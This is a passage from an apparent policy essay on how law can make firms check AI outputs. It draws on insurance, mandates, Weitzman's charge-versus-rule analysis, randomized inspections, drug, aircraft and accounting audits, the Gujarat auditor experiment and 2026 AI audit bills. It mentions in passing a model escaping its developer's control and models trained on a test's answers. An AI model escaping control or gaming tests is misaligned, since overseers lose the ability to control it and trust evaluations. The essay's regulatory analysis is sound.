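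By 2025, Trout had changed his mind about the main reason to require insurance. He estimates that no company has more than $20 billion of property and liability cover in total. A loss of that size could bankrupt some AI startups, but Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay it themselves. For those companies, the more important benefits would be shared safety research and an outside estimate of risks that optimistic executives overlook. He now recommends a narrow mandate that covers only catastrophes and that developers can't meet by insuring themselves through a company they own. Ordinary policies already exclude many of these events, such as warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure.

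Insurers couldn't provide $20 billion of cover quickly. Munich Re's limit is $50 million, one four-hundredth of that amount. A law requiring the full cover before insurers could supply it would in effect ban the developers that needed it, whether or not lawmakers intended that.

Some harms would exceed even $20 billion many times over. Trout suggests the government could insure these itself and charge developers a premium based on the risk. He recognises that this would in effect be a corrective tax, so the government would again have to set a rate for disasters that have never happened. Some of the money could pay for safety research. Developers could lower their premiums by showing that their models were safe, but they would also have a reason to withhold evidence that they weren't.

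## Mandatory checks and the record of safety regulation

Taxes, liability and insurance change what it costs a firm to skip a check, but the firm still decides how much to check. With a mandate, the government makes that decision by legally requiring the firm to carry out a stated check or reach a stated standard. Governments have imposed mandates on factories, medicines, aircraft and company accounts for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

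### Three kinds of mandate

A *required procedure* is a rule about what the firm does. A law might require the payroll vendor to have a person read every change to the code that calculates tax, and an inspector would then have to find out whether someone had read each change.

A *required result* is a standard for the product, and the firm chooses how to meet it. In the worked example, 5% of outputs contain a fault, so a limit of one escaped fault per 100 outputs would make the firm check 80% of its work. If the firm bought a model with a 2% fault rate, it could meet the same limit by checking 50%. Under a procedure that fixed the share at 80%, the new model would save the firm no checking. But the regulator has to count faults to enforce a required result.

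*Approval before sale* means that nobody can buy the product until the regulator has seen enough evidence. This makes most sense when a release is irreversible. Its main drawback is delay, and the regulator has to judge the product from tests instead of ordinary use.

All three can work on a firm that is too poor to pay for the harm it might do. The firm with $50 million in assets had no reason to buy a $40,000 check that would have prevented $50,000 of harm a year. If a law required the check and inspectors enforced it, the firm would have to buy it regardless of its assets.

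### Charges and rules when costs are uncertain

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) compares charges with rules. A regulator that knew every cost and benefit could get the same result with either. In the worked example, it could order the firm to check 80% of its outputs or charge it $300 per escaped fault.

The difference comes from what the regulator doesn't know. If checking turns out to be more expensive than it expected, a firm that faces a charge will check less, while a firm under a rule has to check just as much and pay more. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a charge over a rule is approximately:

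Δ = σ² × (C″ + B″) / (2 × C″²)

C″ is how fast the cost of one more check rises as the firm checks more. B″ is how fast the benefit of one more check changes, and it is negative if that benefit falls. σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of one more check. The charge works better if Δ is positive, which happens when the cost of one more check rises faster than its benefit falls.

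In the worked example, the cost of a check rises from $0 to $25 as the share checked goes from zero to 100%, so C″ is 25. Every check prevents $20 of harm on average, however many the firm makes, so B″ is zero. Suppose checks near the 80% mark are equally likely to cost $5 more or $5 less than the regulator expected. Then σ² is 25, and the charge is better than the mandate by 50 cents per output. Under the charge, the firm checks 60% of its outputs when checks are expensive and all of them when they are cheap, which is the right response in both cases.

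Now suppose experts can repair only a limited number of break-ins at once, so harm climbs steeply when too many faults escape. If the benefit of one more check falls by 50 cents for each extra percentage point checked, B″ is −50 and the rule is better by 50 cents per output. Under a charge, a rise in checking costs could let more faults escape than the experts can handle. Weitzman's example of such a threshold is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming.

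If costs rise extremely steeply, the choice hardly matters. A vendor with a fixed number of qualified reviewers will do about the same amount of human review either way.

Uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the comparison between a charge and a rule unless it is correlated with uncertainty about the cost of checking. The two may well be correlated for AI, because security-critical code can be both unusually hard to check and unusually dangerous. A flat charge would then lead firms to check less when checking mattered most, which favours a rule. A charge that rose with the actual harm would avoid this problem, but the regulator would have to measure the harm from each fault.

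Charges do better when many firms have costs that vary independently. With ten equal vendors in the break-in example, one vendor's cutback would often coincide with another's increase, and the charge would be better than the rule by 40 cents per output. But if all ten used the same AI model and hired the same kind of reviewers, their costs might rise and fall together. If they moved exactly together, the rule would again be better by 50 cents.

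### Two vendors with different costs

A single rule also wastes money when firms differ. Suppose a second vendor has the same fault rate and causes the same harm as the first, but its checks cost twice as much. Checking a share v of its outputs costs $25 × v² per output, compared with $12.50 × v² for the first vendor.

A check is worth making if it costs less than $20, so the first vendor should check 80% of its outputs and the second 40%. A $300 charge on each escaped fault leads both vendors to check these shares. If the regulator has to set one share for both, the best choice is about 53%. The table includes the cost of checking and all the harm for one output from each vendor.

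| Policy | First vendor checks | Second vendor checks | Total per pair of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | $34.75 |
| $300 charge per escaped fault | 80% | 40% | $28.00 |
| Same rule for both, at the best level | 53% | 53% | $29.33 |
| Same rule for both, at the first vendor's best level | 80% | 80% | $32.00 |
| Both must check everything | 100% | 100% | $37.50 |

The best rule costs only $1.33 more per pair than the charge, but the regulator needs to know both vendors' costs to find that rule. A law requiring the vendors to check everything would be worse than no law.

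The regulator could instead require an average of 60% and let the vendors trade. The first would check 80% and sell its surplus to the second, as the factories in Surat did with permits. However, *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can work better than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, and an extra check on a payroll program doesn't make up for a missing check on hospital software.

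### Why a regulator might still choose a rule

The best single rule achieves about 80% of the possible gain in this example. If measuring faults cost over $1.33 more per pair than enforcing the rule, the rule would be cheaper overall. That could easily happen with small vendors, since the sampling audit described earlier cost $12.50 per output for a firm that made 1,000 outputs a month.

Weitzman notes that rules have an advantage when something is hard to measure continuously but cheap to check with a pass-fail test. For example, it is difficult to record how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but fairly easy to see whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Likewise, it would be far easier for an inspector to check whether an AI agent has permission to delete a production database than to measure how often the agent makes mistakes.

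Compliance with a duty to review 53% of outputs is hard to verify, because a log entry doesn't prove that anyone read the work. Regulators may therefore favour checks that are easy to see, even if other checks would catch more faults.

Firms may also resist a rule less than a charge, which would make the rule easier to pass into law. The second vendor would bear about $9.44 per output under the 53% rule and $16 under the charge, because under the charge it would also pay for the faults its checks missed. But under the rule the vendor would sell too much, as it would under negligence, because its price would leave out the harm from those faults.

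Businesses almost always manage their own staff and resources by instruction. According to Weitzman, Ford and General Motors experimented with internal prices in the 1960s and then went back to ordinary planning.

### Random inspections of workplaces

Some of the best evidence on enforcing mandates comes from California. Between 1996 and 2006, the state's workplace safety regulator chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 that were eligible but not chosen, matching each pair by industry, region and, where possible, size.

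Levine (2012) explained the results in testimony to Congress. Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, and the decline in injuries lasted at least five years. About 4.4% of the inspected firms closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, payroll or sales, but the estimate for sales was imprecise and consistent with anything from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise.

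Levine estimates that one inspection saved about $230,000 in medical costs, lost production and lost earnings over five years. He warns that this estimate depends on many assumptions. It applies the 26% fall in costs to all injury losses, and using the 9.4% fall in injuries instead would give a little over $80,000. Neither figure subtracts what firms spent on fixing hazards.

A larger trial found a smaller effect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a study of 13,251 workplaces that the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), entered in an inspection lottery between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces that OSHA chose had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. Inspections cost OSHA about $3,400 each and again had no significant effects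 on business.

The 3% figure probably understates what an inspection does, because OSHA never visited about a fifth of the workplaces it had chosen and, within three years, inspected about a quarter of those it hadn't. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each federal inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. But the researchers fixed their plan for the 3% estimate in advance, so there is less reason to suspect that they chose the most favourable method.

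OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024). The paper estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries on the same budget by predicting where an inspection would help most, which is not always where the record is worst. An AI regulator could use the same approach, but only if it had data on past inspections and their results.

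Levine and his co-authors measured injuries with workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own logs. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so inspections can appear to cause injuries. In the late 1980s, very large factories' reported injury rates more than doubled after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. An AI regulator has no equivalent of the compensation claims. If it relied on vendors' own fault logs, a law that made vendors look harder for faults could appear to make their products worse.

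### Drug approval

Around 1960, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because she found the safety evidence weak. The drug caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them American. In 1962, Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

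Approval causes a less visible harm, because patients go without useful drugs while they wait. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs each year had fallen by more than half since the 1962 law, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. But the law may not explain the whole fall, because drug discovery slowed in other countries too.

In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and approval times roughly halved over the next decade. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved patients well over 100,000 years of life. Patients lost at most about 56,000 years of life to drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew for safety reasons. This is evidence for quick approval over slow approval, but it is little evidence for or against having no approval at all.

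In fiscal year 2026, the FDA charged a fee of about $4.7 million for a drug application with clinical data. A small company can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first application. For most new drugs, the fee is small compared with the cost of the trials and the delay.

The same trade-off applies to AI. Suppose a year's review would deprive users of a product worth $50 million to them. If the review has a one-in-ten chance of stopping a failure that would do $1 billion of harm, it prevents $100 million of harm on average and is worthwhile. If the chance is one in 50, it prevents only $20 million of harm on average, which is less than users lose from the delay.

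The FDA can estimate such chances better than an AI regulator could. It can compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who didn't, and an approved drug stays chemically the same. An AI developer may change its model every few weeks, and customers may use it for tasks that nobody tested. Even drug trials miss some rare side effects, so the FDA keeps collecting reports after approval.

### Aircraft certification

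Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft, its maker has to show the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets safety standards. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of a design, so it authorises some of the maker's own employees to approve work on its behalf.

Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process and entered service in 2017. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. In each crash, false readings from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful late in the design. A 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software and that the FAA had supervised the delegated work poorly.

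Delegation may not have caused the crashes. FAA engineers might have missed the fault themselves, and other aircraft approved under this system have excellent safety records. But the FAA approved the design without fully understanding one of its most dangerous features, and Boeing paid the employees who approved work on the FAA's behalf, much as companies pay their own auditors. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and requires the FAA to vet the employees who act for it.

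Even so, the FAA had information and powers that an AI regulator would lack. Flight recorders survived both crashes, and investigators soon linked the accidents to MCAS. The FAA knew which airlines had the aircraft and grounded the entire American fleet for 20 months. Companies that use AI agents may not keep records detailed enough to reconstruct a failure, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

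### Internal-control audits

Auditing is closer to software checking than engine testing is, because auditors examine records and procedures. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examines two of the law's requirements. Managers of every public company must assess its internal controls, the routines that prevent and catch errors in its accounts. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also test the controls and give an opinion on them, a process called attestation.

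GAO looked at audit fees at a sample of 98 companies between 2019 and 2023. In the year a company lost its exemption from attestation, its fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%. The sample was too small to represent all public companies, and the figure doesn't include the time spent by the company's own staff.

The benefits to companies and investors are harder to measure. One indicator is how often companies restate their accounts, or formally correct figures they have already published. Between 2014 and 2016, an average of 2.5% of the smallest exempt companies made a material restatement each year, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that needed attestation. The rate was 4.0% for "emerging growth" companies, which are exempt for up to five years. But these groups also differ in age, size and complexity, so comparing their rates can't isolate the effect of attestation.

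One study in GAO's review looked at companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong. Auditors had warned early about the controls at only 34% of them. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditors revised after the problem became public.

Share prices don't settle the matter either. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* describes two early studies of how investors reacted to the act. One suggested that the companies least affected by it had higher returns, and the other found the opposite.

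Regulators may soon narrow the requirement considerably. In May 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American public companies, proposed raising the main size threshold from $700 million to $2 billion in publicly held shares. New public companies would also be exempt from the strictest rules until they had reported to the SEC for at least five years, up from one. According to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*, the SEC estimates that about 81% of companies would be exempt from attestation, but that these companies account for only about 6.5% of the value of publicly held shares. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that accounting firms are trying to protect those fees. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objects in a letter to the SEC that Congress meant the exemption for emerging companies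 to be temporary, and that the proposal would make exemption the permanent default. In late November the SEC's proposals were not yet final, and A&O Shearman expected final rules in early 2027 (*The SEC’s Public Company Agenda*, 2026).

When a company restates its accounts, the SEC gets a public, dated record that the earlier ones were wrong under accounting rules common to all companies. AI vendors routinely fix faults without disclosing them, and many tasks have no agreed standard for a correct output. An AI regulator therefore couldn't calculate even the rough error rates that GAO compares.

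### Fixed costs and firms that leave

Critics say mandates favour large firms, because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a firm's size. An extra $219,000 is more than 2% of revenue for a company with $10 million in sales, but about 0.02% for one with $1 billion. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* cites an earlier GAO report in which the smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for the largest. These fees cover the whole audit, not just the new requirement.

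Exempting small firms is the usual answer, and it works fairly well for checks on accounts because a small company's investors can't lose more than they have invested. A firm's size is a worse guide to the harm its AI could do. A small vendor whose code runs inside thousands of other products could do more damage than a large firm that writes advertisements. It would make more sense to base exemptions on how many people depend on the product and what could go wrong.

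Mandates may also discourage new firms. The number of companies on American exchanges has fallen from about 7,800 in 1997 to about 4,700, according to A&O Shearman. But much of that fall came before Sarbanes-Oxley took effect, and GAO found it unclear whether relaxing the rules for emerging companies in 2012 had led more firms to go public. The inspection studies found no harm to existing firms, but they couldn't count firms that never started.

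A minimum standard can also drive out existing firms. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that requiring a level of safety never reduces firms' investment in safety, but that an overly strict requirement can make the AI provider exit. If the provider's product did more harm than good, its exit would be a benefit. Otherwise, customers would lose a useful product, and some might switch to a foreign or open model that the regulator couldn't reach.

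### Checklists and outdated standards

A firm can also comply with a required check without looking for faults. At the company He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all changes without comment, so a law requiring human approval of every change would have been easy to satisfy. The favourable audit opinions on accounts that later proved wrong may be another example, though some of those auditors may have looked carefully and missed the problem.

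Inspectors could test how well reviewers check work by planting known faults in it, much as airport security agencies send undercover testers through checkpoints with fake weapons. This would solve much of the detection problem with the tax on unchecked outputs, where 95% of unread work looks just like checked work. A reviewer who approves work with a planted fault has either not read it or not read it well enough. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted faults, the regulator has a reasonable estimate of how well they would catch similar real ones. The regulator can't plant kinds of fault that nobody knows about, and it would have to remove every planted fault before the work went into use.

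Rules also go out of date, and AI changes much faster than aircraft or medicines do. A required test may measure one model well but be useless for the next, which may have been trained on the answers.

A rule that requires a result usually lasts longer than one that requires a procedure, because firms can adopt better methods without waiting for a new rule. A legislature could set expiry dates for required procedures, so that the regulator has to review each one every two years or so. Firms would then have to rebuild their compliance systems more often, and the cost would be hardest on small firms.

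## Who chooses and pays the verifier

A law can require every payroll vendor to have its code audited, but vendors will hire their own auditors unless the law prohibits it. Each vendor then needs a favourable report, which is cheaper to produce without doing the audit work. A mandate can therefore increase spending on checks without making the results more accurate.

### Why a hired checker goes easy

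Suppose an auditor charges a payroll vendor a flat fee, and a proper audit would cost the auditor $12,000 in staff time. If the auditor reports serious faults, the vendor will hire someone else next year, and the auditor will lose $50,000 in future profit. Signing a favourable report without looking at the code therefore leaves the auditor $62,000 better off than doing a proper audit and reporting serious faults.

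The auditor will do the work and report faults only if:

chance of exposure × loss if exposed > cost of the work + business lost by reporting faults

Suppose a regulator re-checks some reports, always recognises a false one, and can do $200,000 of damage to the auditor by withdrawing its licence.

| Who chooses the auditor | Share of reports re-checked | Auditor's gain from a false report | Auditor's expected loss |
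|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 1% | $62,000 | $2,000 |
| Vendor | 20% | $62,000 | $40,000 |
| Regulator | 1% | $12,000 | $2,000 |
| Regulator | 20% | $12,000 | $40,000 |

Honest reporting is the auditor's most profitable choice only in the last row. Re-checks alone fail because the auditor wants to keep its client, and an assigned auditor that nobody re-checks can still save money by skipping the site visit. Even in the last row, a bribe of more than $28,000 would make a false report more profitable.

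Competition between auditors doesn't help if vendors choose who audits them. Vendors with bad programs look for lenient auditors, and vendors with good programs may just look for cheap ones. Thorough auditors therefore struggle to win business from either.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a possible solution to this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured water and air pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

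The rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

Plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Those that disclosed their payments reported paying about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about $800. Many auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

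The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, which covered the average cost of the work and a small profit.
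3. Engineering colleges re-tested a random 20% of each auditor's readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-tests. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

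Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-tested some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution under both systems.

### What the new system changed

Under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but only 56% were within it in the re-tests, so about 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant. The results for airborne particles are especially suspicious because auditors placed 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while only 19% were in that range in the re-tests. Only 7% of plants were over the limit in the audits, compared with 59% in the re-tests.

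Roughly 165 of the plants under the old system filed a report each year. At the average price, their audits cost about $80,000 a year in total. The regulator trusted the reports so little that its review of them was mostly a formality.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Some cheating continued, and auditors still reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, where the re-tests found 14%.

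In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and those firms reported more violations at plants under the new one. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the change. The same auditors seem to have behaved differently because the incentives were different.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, but the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

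Most of this average cut came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so a plant slightly over it had little reason to change. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

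Honest reports would probably have changed nothing if the regulator had been unwilling to act on them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

### Which parts can be separated

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and re-tests together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. For example, if a central pool paid whichever auditor a plant chose, the plant could still shop for a lenient one.

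The effect of the accuracy bonus is easier to isolate because the bonus started a year later. At the start of the second year, reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, which suggests that auditors had still been understating pollution. But the bonus wasn't randomly assigned. All the auditors in the new system got it at the same time, so something else that changed that season could account for part of the rise.

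The evidence that the re-tests mattered by themselves is weaker. Late in the experiment, audit firms with a recently re-tested client became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because they realised that re-tests could happen there too. Extra income alone can't explain the overall result, since firms working under both systems had the same funds whichever plant they visited.

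The experiment doesn't show who should fund the pool, because the money came from the study's own budget. It also doesn't show how plants would have reacted to a compulsory levy, or whether auditors and plants would have found ways around the system if it had run for more than two years.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest on a much larger scale. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and sold investors shares in the bundles. Investors relied on the agencies to rate how safe each bundle was, but the banks chose and paid the agencies.

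In July 2026, Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* used this history as a warning about AI. If an agency's employee thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused lost business immediately, while the penalty for being too generous came about a decade later and was never large enough to threaten an agency's survival. Government approval of the agencies didn't prevent this.

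It is hard to tell how many of the bad ratings came from this conflict of interest, because an agency can also be honestly wrong about house prices. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that help with this question. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex loan bundles more accurately than its more commercially minded ratings team, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. So the agency had at least some of the relevant knowledge. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake.

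Charging investors removes the bank's influence but brings back free-riding once a rating becomes public. Some investors also prefer generous ratings because their own rules may allow them to buy only highly rated assets.

### Who will audit AI developers

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside audits of AI. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins calls it the first American law to require annual independent audits of the largest developers of the most advanced models (*Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

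From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire an auditor to check whether it is following its own published safety framework. According to a summary of the act by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer. That presumably rules out owning shares but not collecting a fee, and the hope of another year's fee gave Gujarat's auditors a reason to please their clients.

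The conflict could be worse for AI. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so an auditor that specialises in those models can't easily replace a lost client. A developer could also make its audits easier to pass by promising less. The act limits this by listing topics the framework must cover, including catastrophic risks and cybersecurity, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

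Unlike Gujarat's old system, the Illinois act requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Outside experts may notice if an auditor keeps missing obvious problems, although the redactions could hide the evidence. LegiScan lists no provision for assigning auditors at random or re-testing their work.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence. Under SB 813, a state agency must set up a way of choosing and supervising "independent verification organizations" by 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An analysis for the California Assembly, written before the final amendments, describes these as registered auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. SB 813's official digest mentions no duty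 on developers to hire one, so California may end up with better auditors but few audits. In Illinois, developers will be audited, but they can choose any qualified auditor.

At the federal level, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team that tests the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports. The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single test method.

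Anthropic already gives some outside evaluators inside access, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require evaluators with "employee-like access" at other companies too. An embedded evaluator can see tests and internal discussions that an annual visitor would miss. But a company that grants this access voluntarily can also end it. Amodei argues that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

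| | Who selects the checker | Who pays | Who sees the results | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant and the regulator | Anything from a warning to closure |
| Gujarat, new system | A random draw | A central pool | The plant and the regulator | The same penalties |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | State officials and the public, with redactions | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
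| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state approves verifiers, and developers may hire them | Presumably the developer | The state gets an annual report from each approved verifier | No penalty for developers in SB 813's digest |
| White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | A committee of the company's board | The committee ensures that the company fixes the problem |

The Illinois penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue would lose 0.2% of it to a $1 million penalty. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, since it gives victims no right to sue over violations.

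### Proposals since October 2026

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with lawmakers. Under the draft, outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

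That condition would prevent the crudest deals, in which a developer pays only for a favourable report. It wouldn't remove the larger incentive, which is to keep the developer's business. The auditor in the payroll example already gets a flat fee, and it files a false report to protect the $50,000 it hopes to earn in later years. To remove that incentive, the bill would have to require either that someone other than the developer choose the evaluator or that the evaluator have a long contract the developer couldn't cancel.

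Under Anthropic's proposed bill, evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but only if it threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An honest report of a smaller danger couldn't stop a release, much as plants in Gujarat that slightly exceeded the pollution limit faced little risk of punishment.

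The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, and could end Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit takes place. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the bill as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legislative language and didn't include everything the company wanted. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has since said it will revise the bill.

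On 30 November, Amodei published a new outline for legislation. He now proposes compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and a power to block models whose safeguards are too weak for their abilities. Unlike government testers, licensed third parties might have a client to lose, depending on who hired them.

The White House hasn't proposed anything comparable. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that a new "Super Intelligence Force", announced on 4 October, will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

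### The dispute over licensed private verifiers

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments would license private companies to do most of the regulating. The government would decide which outcomes were acceptable, and the private regulators would compete to find the best ways of achieving them. A regulator that failed to achieve them could lose its licence.

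The non-profit Fathom has promoted a similar but optional scheme. Developers that join must get a certificate from a licensed verifier, and in return they receive some protection from lawsuits. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that this would separate the technical facts from politics. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of California's bill.

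Private verifiers might hire better engineers than a government can and update their tests faster than a legislature can update a law. They would also have a commercial reason to invent cheaper and more accurate tests, as long as customers wanted accuracy.

Scholl thinks developers would want speed and low cost instead, so verifiers would do the minimum that kept their licences. Some buyers of AI might even see light checking as a sign that a developer was concentrating on useful features. He also points out that Fathom's verifiers would have no serious penalty except dropping a paying client, whereas the private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's proposal could impose others.

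The threat of losing a licence may not be credible either. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost its customers after the scandal, and governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. Scholl notes that the accountants of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000.

Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for lenient verifiers, but he argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. The Gujarat experiment suggests that he overstates the problem, because auditors there couldn't compete for clients but still earned more if they were accurate. A government could likewise assign verifiers at random and give more work, or higher fees, to those whose findings held up.

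This only works if someone can tell which findings were right. A second team could repeat the tests on a stored copy of the model and catch a verifier that never ran them. The engineering colleges in Gujarat knew exactly which pollutants to measure, but AI verifiers may not know which tests are adequate. If two of them run the same inadequate test, their results will match and both will earn the bonus.

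Protection from lawsuits is the riskiest part of the scheme. Under an early version of SB 813, courts would have had to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, and anyone suing over an injury or property damage would have had to prove otherwise. Suppose such a certificate halved the $300 that the firm in the worked example expects to pay others for each escaped fault. The firm would then choose to check 50% of its outputs instead of 80%. It would still check 80% if the verifier required it, but a certificate from a lenient verifier would make the firm less careful than it would have been without one.

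The final digest of SB 813 no longer includes this protection. According to InfoCom, Amodei's November outline also rejects it and would keep companies liable under existing law even if they followed the new rules. Without it, developers would have less reason to join a voluntary scheme, so the scheme's supporters would have to find another incentive or make joining compulsory.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

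Another proposal would give the job to a single organisation that the industry helps to run. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American securities brokers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version in the summer of 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk praised the idea.

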